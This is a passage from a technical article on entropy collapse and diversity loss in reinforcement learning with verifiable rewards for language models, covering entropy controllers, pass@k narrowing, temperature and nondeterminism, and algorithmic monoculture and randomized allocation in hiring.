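Like the bonus, a higher temperature also makes nonsense more likely. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 99%, a sensible alternative has 1%, and 150,000 invalid tokens share 0.001% between them. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 doubles the alternative's probability to about 2%, but multiplies the invalid tokens' combined probability by about 50, to 0.05%. If every position had these probabilities, the share of 1,000-token answers without an invalid token would drop from 99% to 61%. Cutting off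 the least likely tokens before sampling avoids most of this problem, but also removes very rare correct tokens.

A fixed higher temperature also can't prevent the reward from causing lock-in, though it does delay it, as in the urn with a softmax on counts. If training improves the policy at the temperature used for sampling, the model can cancel the effect by learning larger differences between its scores. At T = 2, differences twice as large give the same probabilities as the original differences at T = 1. The delay may still be worthwhile, because rare correct answers come up more often in the meantime.

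Hu and colleagues avoid the leak by randomising whole answers instead of single tokens. Their method, Info-GRPO, samples 16 training answers to each problem, half from the ordinary prompt and half from a prompt with an added line that names a random seed from 1 to 10. The objective mildly rewards entropy under the ordinary prompt and more strongly penalises it under prompts with a seed. Different seeds can thus lead to different solutions, while the model generates each one with little randomness. Hu and colleagues use the seeds only in training, and report that these meaningless numbers worked better than hints describing a particular method.

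### Steering towards a target

A fixed entropy bonus applies the same pressure throughout training, so the resulting entropy depends on other conditions. With feedback control, the training program measures entropy at each step, compares it with a target and adjusts the pressure. The table shows how five methods do this. The first, from the Skywork-OR1 project, is an adaptive bonus that Jin and colleagues tested.

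| Method | Target | What it adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive bonus | A minimum, here the starting entropy | Switches the bonus on below the minimum, and raises or lowers its coefficient by a fixed amount each step |
| AEnt | A range set in advance | Raises the coefficient below the range and lowers it above |
| SIREN | Starting entropy of the selected positions | The pull back grows with the distance from the target |
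| REPO | Starting entropy | Doubles or halves the strength of a correction, and can reverse it |
| ADAPO | Starting entropy | Moves the upper clipping limit by 5% of its value, between 20% and 32% |

REPO and ADAPO come from Petrenko and colleagues. REPO replaces each token's advantage A with

A − β × (ln p − average of ln p)

which makes the reward for a common token smaller and the penalty for a rare one milder. For one version they prove that this is equivalent to an entropy bonus. It uses only the probability of the token that the model actually wrote, however, so the program doesn't need to store scores for the whole vocabulary. The controller's main advantage is its range. In REPO-R, the version they tested most, the strength starts at 0.001 and can reach its maximum of 0.05 in six doublings. If entropy rises too far, the correction shrinks and then changes sign, after which it pushes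 entropy down.

ADAPO starts from DAPO's upper clipping limit of 28%. It raises the limit to a maximum of 32% in three steps if entropy is too low, and lowers it to 20% in seven steps if entropy is too high. At 20% the upper and lower clipping limits are equal, and entropy normally falls by itself.

These controllers stabilize entropy, which a fixed setting could not do. REPO-R and ADAPO kept entropy steady in training, whereas GRPO lost nearly all of it and DAPO's sometimes grew uncontrollably. In Jin and colleagues' run with the adaptive bonus, entropy dropped sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of the run without a bonus, which had levelled off early.

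That early drop points to a limit of feedback control, which reacts only after entropy has fallen. By then, some rare solutions may have become too unlikely to come up in training, and when the average entropy recovers, the probability may go to other tokens. All five controllers also measure entropy per token, which is a poor indicator of whether the model still has several ways to solve a problem. Using the starting entropy as the target is convenient but could preserve mistakes, because a model should become more certain about some things as it learns.

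### How much do test scores improve?

The table shows the change in average accuracy on single answers to maths problems, in percentage points, relative to GRPO or a close variant. Each average covers five tests. "Own method" means SIREN for Jiang and colleagues and Info-GRPO for Hu and colleagues.

| Study and model | Fixed bonus | Adaptive bonus | DAPO | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov | Own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
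| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +0.3 | – | – | −1.2 | +0.3 | +1.9 |
| Hu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | – | −0.8 | −2.5 | −1.9 | −1.9 | +0.2 |
| Hu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | – | +2.9 | +1.8 | – | – | +4.0 |
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | – | – | 0.0 | +3.3 | −1.1 | – |
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | +1.8 | −3.1 (before it failed) | +4.0 | – |

DAPO, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov each helped in some comparisons and hurt in others. Many of the differences are probably noise. Yu and colleagues trained each model once and tested it on one answer per problem. KL-Cov's four-point lead with the 7B model comes from solving nine more problems across three small contests, and it did worse than GRPO on the 500 problems of MATH-500. SIREN and Info-GRPO did best in the papers that introduced them, as new methods usually do, so independent comparisons would be more informative.

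The results on AppWorld, the test with simulated apps, are more encouraging for feedback control. REPO-R and ADAPO scored higher there than GRPO and DAPO, the methods they build on. Petrenko and colleagues also trained models on one task and then another. Models whose entropy had collapsed under GRPO learned the second task poorly, while those trained with DAPO or REPO could still explore.

Yet the best AppWorld result in that paper came from a method with no entropy control. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen-3-32B with RLOO and the more precise number format. The model completed 79% of the normal test tasks and 71% of the harder ones, a record when they submitted it. RLOO needs fresh answers at every update, so generating answers and updating the model can't run in parallel, which slows training on large clusters. Where a developer can accept the slowdown, removing avoidable causes of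 collapse looks like a better first step than adding a bonus to offset them.

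## Does keeping entropy high give better or more varied answers?

Feedback control can hold a language model's entropy near a target, but this is useful only if it makes the answers better or more varied. High entropy early in training seems to help a model find good solutions and learn new tasks later. But average entropy per token is a poor guide to accuracy or variety, because useful alternatives, rewordings and mistakes all raise it. Raising the temperature also does little to recover a correct approach once training has made it very unlikely.

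### A formula that links entropy to scores

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui and colleagues found that a model's test score during training closely follows the formula

R = −a × exp(H) + b

where R is the score, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training problems. As entropy falls to zero, the score rises to a ceiling of b − a. With invented values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, the score is 34% at an entropy of 0.6, 48% at 0.1 and 50% at zero. A model whose entropy had dropped to 0.1 would then have only about two points left to gain, however long training continued.

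The team trained 11 base models, which had received only their initial training on large amounts of text, on maths and coding problems. They used no entropy bonus and no penalty for moving away from the starting point, then fitted this curve to the results. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted scores over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. The curve's constants were the same for three training algorithms and changed smoothly with model size.

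This relationship is impressively regular, but it doesn't show that a model has to lose entropy to improve. In these runs, entropy fell and scores rose, both quickly at first and then slowly. Growing skill could have caused both changes and still produced a smooth curve between them. A better test is to control entropy separately and see whether the maximum score changes.

The ceiling on accuracy depends on how developers train the model. Cui and colleagues designed KL-Cov, among other methods, to slow entropy collapse. verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for a training library, reports that Qwen2.5-32B averaged 52.2% on maths tests with KL-Cov, compared with 45.8% with GRPO, and gained about 15 points on each of two AIME contests. With the adaptive bonus that Jin and colleagues tested, accuracy kept rising while entropy fluctuated around its target. Cui and colleagues' formula can't account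 for this, because it gives only one score for each level of entropy. They doubt that the formula is universal, because other studies with different models or training data found different patterns.

### Entropy during training

Entropy may matter most while the model is still searching for solutions. Petrenko and colleagues added up a model's entropy over all its training steps and found that this total was a better guide to test accuracy than the final entropy. Runs that lost entropy early did worse, while runs whose entropy differed only in the last few steps scored about the same.

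Part of this correlation is automatic because the researchers compared checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). The total can only grow from one checkpoint to the next, and accuracy usually grows too. The differences between algorithms are better evidence, and they were clearer on AppWorld than on AIME. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that the Qwen-3 models had already received so much training aimed at AIME that they had little left to discover.

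Their strongest evidence, mentioned earlier, is that models whose entropy had collapsed under GRPO learned a second task poorly. On average over three random seeds, this happened both when models moved from AIME to AppWorld and when they moved from AppWorld to AIME. A model can therefore score well on one task and still have become hard to train on another.

Collapse also seems to make a model's confidence less trustworthy. Jin and colleagues found that models with more severe entropy collapse were more poorly calibrated, meaning their confidence was a worse match for their accuracy.

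*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy was high at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", and where models checked their own work or tried rare solutions. But entropy is naturally high wherever several continuations make sense, so raising it elsewhere wouldn't necessarily lead to more checking or more original solutions.

### Which uncertainty did training remove?

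Yu and colleagues trained models of two sizes with six methods and found no stable link between entropy and accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero in the first quarter of training, yet the larger model scored 71% on MATH-500, close to GRPO's 72%. In the smaller model, Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy and ended with some of the lowest entropy. KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training but scored lower.

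They explain this by splitting entropy into parts. Let Y be a model's complete answer to a problem and p the chance that it is correct. The entropy of the answer is then exactly

H(Y) = H(correct or not) + p × H(Y among correct answers) + (1 − p) × H(Y among wrong answers)

The entropy among correct answers splits again, into uncertainty about which strategy the model uses and uncertainty about how it words that strategy. (The full version also separates out correct answers that rest on faulty reasoning.)

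Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, using two strategies equally often, each with four equally likely wordings. The rest of the time, it gives one of 32 equally likely wrong answers. Two training runs each raise its accuracy to 90%. The first keeps both strategies but only one wording of each, and the second keeps one strategy with two wordings. The table shows how much each part contributes to the total entropy, in bits.

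| Source of uncertainty | Before training | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is correct | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Which correct strategy | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 |
| How the strategy is worded | 1.00 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Which wrong answer | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.87 | 1.87 |

Both runs end with the same entropy, although only the second has lost a strategy. In both, most of the drop in entropy came from making fewer mistakes, which is the goal of training.

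The trained models had higher entropy per token in wrong answers than in correct ones for all six methods at both model sizes. When Yu and colleagues compared answers to the same questions, the difference was still clear in 10 of the 12 cases. A method that keeps overall entropy high may therefore mostly preserve the model's uncertainty when it answers wrongly.

To measure variety directly, they grouped correct answers by strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies, exp(H), where H is the entropy of the distribution over strategies. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model. Clip-Cov is missing because that training run failed.

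| Method | Average accuracy | pass@64 on MATH-500 | Effective strategies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19.5% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 31.7% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 33.4% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| KL-Cov | 35.7% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 31.0% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 31.4% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

Every method lost some strategies. EP-GRPO and GTPO had nearly the same average accuracy, but EP-GRPO kept more strategies, and the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts (pass@64) was about five percentage points higher. The five trained models rank in the same order by strategies kept and by pass@64.

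These results come from only five models, all from one family and each trained once. Another language model judged whether the reasoning was valid, and Yu and colleagues didn't measure the entropy that comes from wording. The results are good evidence against using overall entropy as a target, but only weak evidence that keeping more strategies causes a higher pass@64.

### Does RLVR narrow what a model can solve?

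If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k for that problem is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Training raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem but lowers it to 0.01% on the second. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) then rises from 5% to 45%, while the average chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) drops from 96% to 50%.

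Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. RLVR-trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely without adding new kinds of reasoning, though distillation from a stronger model could add them.

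Lucky guesses can't explain much of the base model's success on the hardest school maths problems it solved. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on these problems and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found the same pattern in two smaller Qwen models, on both training and test problems.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) suggests that ordinary RLVR might not extend the range of problems a model can solve because the model produces no correct answers to the hardest ones for training to reinforce. The paper argues that a suitable curriculum can overcome this by controlling what the model practises on.

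Other researchers found that RLVR adds abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a growing number of others. Some of the gains could be luck. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row and a 40% chance of solving it in the next 256, even without training. In a second, more convincing experiment, the training updates came only from problems with no correct answers in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

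*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can create new abilities by improving the separate steps of a long solution. For example, if a problem requires ten steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the problem about six times in a million attempts. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it solves the problem in about 35% of attempts. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem it almost never solved before. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition.

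*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also provides some evidence from inside the models. It identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clearly present by the end, though they may have existed earlier in a form too weak to measure.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, concludes that the effect of RLVR depends on how close a task is to the limit of the base model's ability. RLVR mainly makes a model more consistent on problems it can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems slightly too hard for it. This seems right, and it means an unchanged pass@k can hide both gains and losses.

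### Losing solutions at the first step

Training can make a model stop using a solution without making it less able to carry that solution out. Zhou and Li (2026) showed this in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, using the number puzzle Countdown. A program can list every solution to a Countdown puzzle, so the researchers knew exactly which ones had disappeared. They grouped solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and operation, such as "4 ×".

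When Qwen2.5-3B was trained with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 5% to 29% between steps 50 and 275. But in 320 attempts it found only 11% of all solutions, down from 34%. Some of the lost solutions belonged to problems the model could no longer solve, but even on problems it solved at both stages, the share it found fell from 56% to 29%.

Zhou and Li took correct solutions written by a program and measured how likely the model was to produce them at training steps 25 and 275. Between those steps, training reduced the probability of each token by a factor of about 90 on average up to the first operation, but by a factor of only about 1.3 after it.

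The model could still use many of the openings it no longer chose. When Zhou and Li supplied a particular opening, the model completed a valid solution 21% of the time at step 275, up from 11% at step 50. It succeeded 53% of the time with 28 openings that had disappeared from its own attempts. Longer problems leave more room for later mistakes, but the same early narrowing appeared on six maths tests with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters.

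RLVR doesn't always narrow a model this much. OLMo-3 7B went through supervised training, DPO and then RLVR. From the end of supervised training to the end of RLVR, its average pass@64 rose from 78.1% to 82.8%, while the entropy of its first calculation fell only from 1.19 to 1.14. In Qwen2.5-7B, where RLVR directly followed pretraining, that entropy fell by 30% and pass@64 hardly changed. The two models differ in too many ways to tell which part of OLMo's training kept its answers varied.

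### One favourite out of hundreds of correct answers

*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models' correct answers on six maths tests before and after GRPO training. In one set of results, all three measures of variety fell on every test.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoided the problem of deciding when two answers differ only in wording. Their benchmark, ModeBench, uses tasks with many correct solutions, such as colouring a graph or planning with a set of ingredients, and a program identifies which solution each answer represents. Their measure is the chance that two correct answers to a problem use different solutions. This is D from the section on drift, applied only to correct answers.

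Training reduced the variety of Qwen2.5-3B's answers in 14 of 15 comparisons across three algorithms and five kinds of task. In the most extreme case, the model could solve 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterwards.

Much larger models also produced little variety. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, answered 32 problems of each kind 512 times. On the hardest Python problems tested, it found an average of 1.3 different solutions out of about 355. It did better on the ingredient-planning problems, finding five to seven out of about 16. All seven commercial models in the study were similarly narrow, but RLVR isn't necessarily the cause, because d'Aliberti and colleagues couldn't test earlier versions of these models. Prompt wording also had an effect, since removing a hint about the order of operations raised GPT-5.6 Sol's variety on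 algebra problems.

They also tested whether protecting variety during training improves accuracy. Their method stores one example of every correct solution the model finds and keeps training on all of them equally. For comparison, they ran a version that stores only the first correct solution to each problem, to separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of repeating past successes. The table shows averages for Qwen2.5-0.5B over the five kinds of task.

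| Training | pass@8 | Chance that two correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | 44% | 0.4% |
| One stored solution per problem | 71% | 22% |
| All discovered solutions stored | 80% | 37% |

Three quarters of the gain in pass@8 came from repeating a single past success. Storing further solutions helped too, but mostly added variety.

### Can a higher temperature bring the variety back?

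A higher temperature can't undo a large change in probabilities without making the text incoherent. Suppose training reduces the probability of an alternative opening from 10% to 0.01%, which raises the odds against it from 9:1 to 9,999:1. Sampling at temperature T raises these odds to the power 1/T, so restoring 9:1 odds takes a temperature of about 4.2. At that temperature, more than 99% of sampled tokens would be invalid in the earlier example, where 150,000 invalid tokens share a probability of 0.001%.

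Zhou and Li compared moderately raising the temperature with methods that use the weights from step 50, when the model still had more variety. The table shows results from 64 attempts at each of 100 Countdown problems.

| Change to the model from step 275 | Accuracy per attempt | Share of all solutions found |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 0.7) | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Temperature 1 | 26.4% | 12.7% |
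| Late layers blended with those from step 50 | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Half the attempts made by the step-50 model | 16.1% | 21.1% |

The higher temperature recovered few solutions and slightly reduced accuracy. Blending in old weights recovered more with no loss of accuracy, so it makes sense to save early checkpoints even if a later one scores higher. Dividing attempts equally among the possible openings also helped, but that requires a program that can already identify which openings can work.

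The small trained models on ModeBench gained even less from changes in temperature. d'Aliberti and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.5 to 2, and on graph colouring the chance that two correct answers differed never exceeded 2.1%, compared with 56% for a model trained with stored solutions and sampled at temperature 1. Sampling more answers didn't help much either.

Larger models responded in different ways. In the table, GPT-5.6 Sol ran with its reasoning switched off. The last column also counts problems the model failed to solve, so its values can be below 1.

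| Model | Temperature | Accuracy per answer | Different correct solutions in 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 62.1% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 59.1% | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 55.9% | 1.15 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1 | 98.7% | 1.61 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.5 | 96.4% | 1.66 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 96.6% | 1.93 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5 | 21.3% | 0.98 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's answers became more varied at higher temperatures, partly because it solved more of the problems at least once. On the problems it solved, the average number of different solutions rose from 1.03 at temperature 0 to 1.44 at temperature 2. Grok's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Kimi mostly broke down at temperature 1.5, where 696 of its 960 answers ran to the length limit. Raising the temperature can help a model that still gives alternative answers a reasonable probability, but developers have to test each model separately.

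Using two models is a safer way to get varied answers than changing the temperature. When d'Aliberti and colleagues took four answers from each of two commercial models, without changing the temperature, every pair produced more distinct solutions than its two models averaged when each gave eight answers alone. The gain was only 0.12 to 0.27 solutions per problem.

### Open-ended requests

Combining models may help less with creative writing, where different models often produce the same ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each at temperature 1. Ordinary sampling varied the wording, but nearly all the answers fell into two groups, a large one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver.

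*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) traces part of this narrowness to training on ratings from people, who tend to prefer familiar text. It proposes asking a model for several answers with their probabilities, instead of asking for one answer several times. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. A model asked for a single joke tends to give its most likely one, but a request for five leads it to produce others. The method also works with a higher temperature, which varies the wording of each joke.

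## What predictability is given up to avoid lock-in?

Varied answers are harder to predict, and people who test or audit a system often want predictable ones. But a system can be predictable in two ways. It is repeatable if the same input gives the same output today, and foreseeable if someone who knows its rules can tell where it will end up. The recipe site with two equally good pancake recipes can have either property without the other.

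| How the site picks its top recipe | Repeatable? | Long-run shares foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most-clicked | Yes | No, early clicks decide which recipe wins |
| At random, in proportion to past choices | No | No, any split is possible |
| The same, but with a coin toss on 10% of visits | No | Yes, 50 / 50 |
| A and B in turn | Yes | Yes, 50 / 50 |

Greedy choice, which always picks the option that looks best so far, is repeatable, but it lets early accidents determine the long-run result. Enough steady randomness prevents this, but makes individual choices unpredictable. Taking turns among the options makes both the individual choices and the long-run result predictable, but ignores what visitors like.

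### How small accidents pick a winner

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, studied markets in which a technology improves as more people adopt it. In a working-paper version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), two types of buyer, R and S, arrive in random order and in equal numbers. If n_A and n_B people have already bought technologies A and B, the payoffs are

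for an R buyer: a_R + r n_A from A, or b_R + r n_B from B

for an S buyer: a_S + s n_A from A, or b_S + s n_B from B

R buyers have a natural preference for A and S buyers for B, but each buyer chooses whichever technology offers the higher return when they arrive. When r and s are positive, an S buyer switches to A once A's lead exceeds (b_S − a_S)/s, and an R buyer switches to B once B's lead exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r. Until one group switches, the lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each purchase, and after that everyone buys the same technology.

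Suppose R buyers value A 12 units more than B, S buyers value B 8 units more than A, and each earlier sale of a technology adds 0.5 units to its value. A wins if it gets 17 sales ahead, and B wins if it gets 25 ahead. If everyone used the same technology, A would be worth an average of two units more per buyer than B. Yet B wins 17 times in 42, or about 40% of the time, and the contest lasts only 425 sales on average.

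Arthur judges such a market by whether it is

- predictable, meaning that an observer who knows the payoffs but not the order of arrival can forecast market shares with an error that shrinks to zero;
- flexible, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in one technology's payoffs can still affect some later choices;
- efficient, meaning that the purchases people made never pay either type less than the ones they passed over.

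With increasing returns, the market is not guaranteed to be any of these. In the example, once A leads by 1,000 sales, winning back even an S buyer, who prefers B, would take a subsidy of more than 492 units. If r and s are −0.5 instead, buyers avoid whichever technology gets too far ahead, so the lead stays within about 25 sales and the shares approach 50/50. Early on, nobody can predict the next buyer's choice in either market, but the final outcome is unpredictable only with increasing returns.

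The buyers in this model follow a fixed rule, so the same arrivals would always produce the same winner, but this is little help to a forecaster who can't know the arrivals in advance. Random choice doesn't necessarily help either, because a few coin tosses, as in the majority urn, would make single choices less predictable without making the winner easier to predict.

### Eight histories of the same songs

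History happens only once, so it is hard to prove that a real winner was lucky. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, solved this by running several histories side by side. Their website, the Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants. Some saw only the songs. The site randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero.

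In one version of the experiment the songs appeared in a grid, in random order. In another they appeared in a list with the most-downloaded on top, which made the influence of earlier visitors stronger. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient. They defined the unpredictability of a song as the average of

|m_j − m_k|

over all pairs of worlds j and k, where m_j is the song's share of downloads in world j. A song with the same share everywhere scores zero.

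Salganik and colleagues found that stronger social influence made songs' success more unequal and less predictable. A site that sorts songs by popularity therefore ranks them by a more repeatable rule than one that shuffles them, but its hits are harder to predict. Quality still limited the role of luck. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but those in between could end up almost anywhere.

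A later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed visitors songs ranked in reverse order of popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs eventually recovered. Listeners' own tastes can act as a brake, but mainly where songs differ greatly in quality.

### Temperature zero is not fully repeatable

Many uses of language models depend on repeatable output. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists evaluations, models that grade other models' answers, and regression tests, which check that an update hasn't broken anything. Repeatability also matters for equal treatment, because two identical loan applications should arguably get the same answer. It also makes it easier to support a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. If a model gives a dangerous answer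 to some prompt once in 1,000 runs, a tester who tries that prompt 100 times will miss the problem 90% of the time. With a repeatable model, one run is enough to show how it answers that prompt, though not how it answers slightly different ones.

Developers often set the temperature to zero for these reasons. This removes the random draw, but the scores can still vary. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. Servers handle many users' requests in batches, and the shape of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can reverse their ranking, and all later text builds on the change.

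*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B at temperature zero, alone and in four different batches. In a batch of eight identical prompts the answer changed from token 58 onwards, while the other three batches gave the original text. A single prompt can't show how often this happens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much test scores varied under greedy decoding across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in the bfloat16 format, accuracy on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of up to 9%, or nearly three of the 30 problems. With 32-bit numbers the standard deviation was close to zero.

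Reasoning models varied more than others, probably because they write more. If rounding changed one token in 10,000, a 100-token answer would stay the same 99% of the time and a 10,000-token answer only 37% of the time. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026), a study of how test settings affect model rankings, treats greedy decoding as deterministic. This assumption is fairly safe for the study's answers, which are at most eight tokens long, but would be a mistake for long chains of thought.

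Engineers can fix the order of the additions with specially written programs. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against making models fully deterministic, this gives bit-for-bit identical output but has a drawback. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* instead tries to train models to keep the scores of the top two tokens further apart, so that rounding can't reverse their order. Wider gaps would presumably also lower the model's entropy, reducing the variety that later training needs.

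Rounding differences don't work as a brake on loops, because they change a model's choice only when the top options are nearly tied. They can't stop a repetition that has a 99% probability. A developer who chooses temperature zero therefore gives up exploration without guaranteeing repeatable output.

### When many employers share one model

Repeatability can cause harm when many institutions use the same model. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that one employer's arbitrary rejection doesn't in itself wrong an applicant, because employers have no general duty to choose well. But a shared model can repeat the same mistake at every employer that uses it and shut someone out of a whole field, and an arbitrary rule can't justify that exclusion.

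One recommendation is to choose at random among equally good models. Suppose two models each find nine of the ten qualified applicants, but one misses Alice and the other misses Juan. If ten employers all use the first model, Alice gets ten rejections. If each employer tosses a coin to choose a model, her chance of ten rejections falls to 1 in 1,024, and every employer still finds nine qualified applicants.

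*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. All the employers used models from pymetrics that score people on how they play online games. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. If rejections were independent at the average rate of 42%, the figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. The paper's own comparison, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, also found a significant excess.

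Some of that excess could reflect real differences between applicants, because accurate employers would agree even if they never shared a model. Bommasani and colleagues point out that rejections were close to independent in an earlier study of 108 large American firms. But that study used invented résumés designed to be equally appealing, so employers had little to agree on.

The audit depended on the models always giving the same answer to the same game data, which let pymetrics rerun a sample of applicants through 495 of them. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But if people had applied only to jobs connected to those they had tried for, they would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

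### Should scarce places go by lottery?

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, make a broader case, based on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, fairness requires giving each an equal chance. Broome thinks it implausible that a patient with a very slightly weaker claim should then have no chance at all. He therefore favours a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims, in which a person with claim c_i has the chance

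c_i / (c_1 + c_2 + ...)

of winning each draw. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that it would be very unfair if someone with a trivial claim won against someone who would otherwise die. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, which gives some places to the strongest candidates outright and draws lots only near the cut-off.

Suppose four employers each have 50 interviews to offer and rank the same 200 applicants identically. Without a lottery, the same 50 people get all the interviews. If each employer instead picks the top 25 outright and draws the other 25 at random from the next 50, about 72 people get at least one interview. In the paper's simulations with more than two institutions, the best partial lotteries cut the share of people rejected by every institution by more than 20%, while reducing the institutions' expected benefit by 2%.

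Randomization also reduced accuracy only slightly in Swiss unemployment records, where the task was to choose a quarter of job-seekers for help. Only about 63% of the people chosen by the ordinary ranking stayed unemployed for at least a year, and a lottery near the cut-off lowered this by 0.8%. A better method trained 11 models on different halves of the data, helped everyone whom all 11 picked, and gave others a chance in proportion to the number of models that picked them. For one type of model, this lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the same amount of randomness near the cut-off. Like Thompson sampling, it works better because it randomizes most where the evidence is weakest. Jain and colleagues would not use lotteries in criminal justice, where each defendant's case should be judged on its own facts.

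Hedden and Raghavan (2026) give the strongest reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share a model. With a shared model, the first firm hires its favourite, the next hires the runner-up, and so on. Lotteries change who goes without a job, but not how many people do. This is convincing for jobs, because a person can hold only one, but less so for interviews, where the same 50 people can take every place.

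They also doubt that intermediate chances are always fairer. If a stronger and a weaker candidate should have chances of 90% and 10%, giving the stronger one the job outright comes closer to that than a coin toss does. A shared model may also benefit successful applicants, who get offers from every firm and can take their favourite. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) cites a model in which sharing makes firms worse off but applicants better off on average. A practical obstacle is that people strongly dislike randomness in automated decisions about them, according to the review *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025).

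Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously the objection that shared models explore too little. They simulated 1,000 greedy choices between two bandit arms. When separate groups learned only from their own results, the combined data identified the better arm more often than when everyone learned from the same results, because one group's bad luck didn't mislead the rest. In a hiring version with 100 candidates, separate firms again did better than firms that shared one equally accurate model. But a shared model that pooled all the firms' initial information earned an even higher total reward. Pooling would often be difficult in practice. A shared model could also explore by using upper confidence bounds, if its users accepted some worse choices today.

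### Could people's beliefs lock in?

A shared model may also narrow what people think. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that language models learn beliefs from people, repeat them with authority, and then learn them again from the people they have influenced.

In their mathematical model, an AI and N − 1 people estimate an unknown number. All of them make noisy observations of their own. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ_1, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ_2. People treat the AI as an independent source, although its belief already includes theirs, so they count their own evidence twice. Each trip round the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by

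(N − 1) λ_1 λ_2

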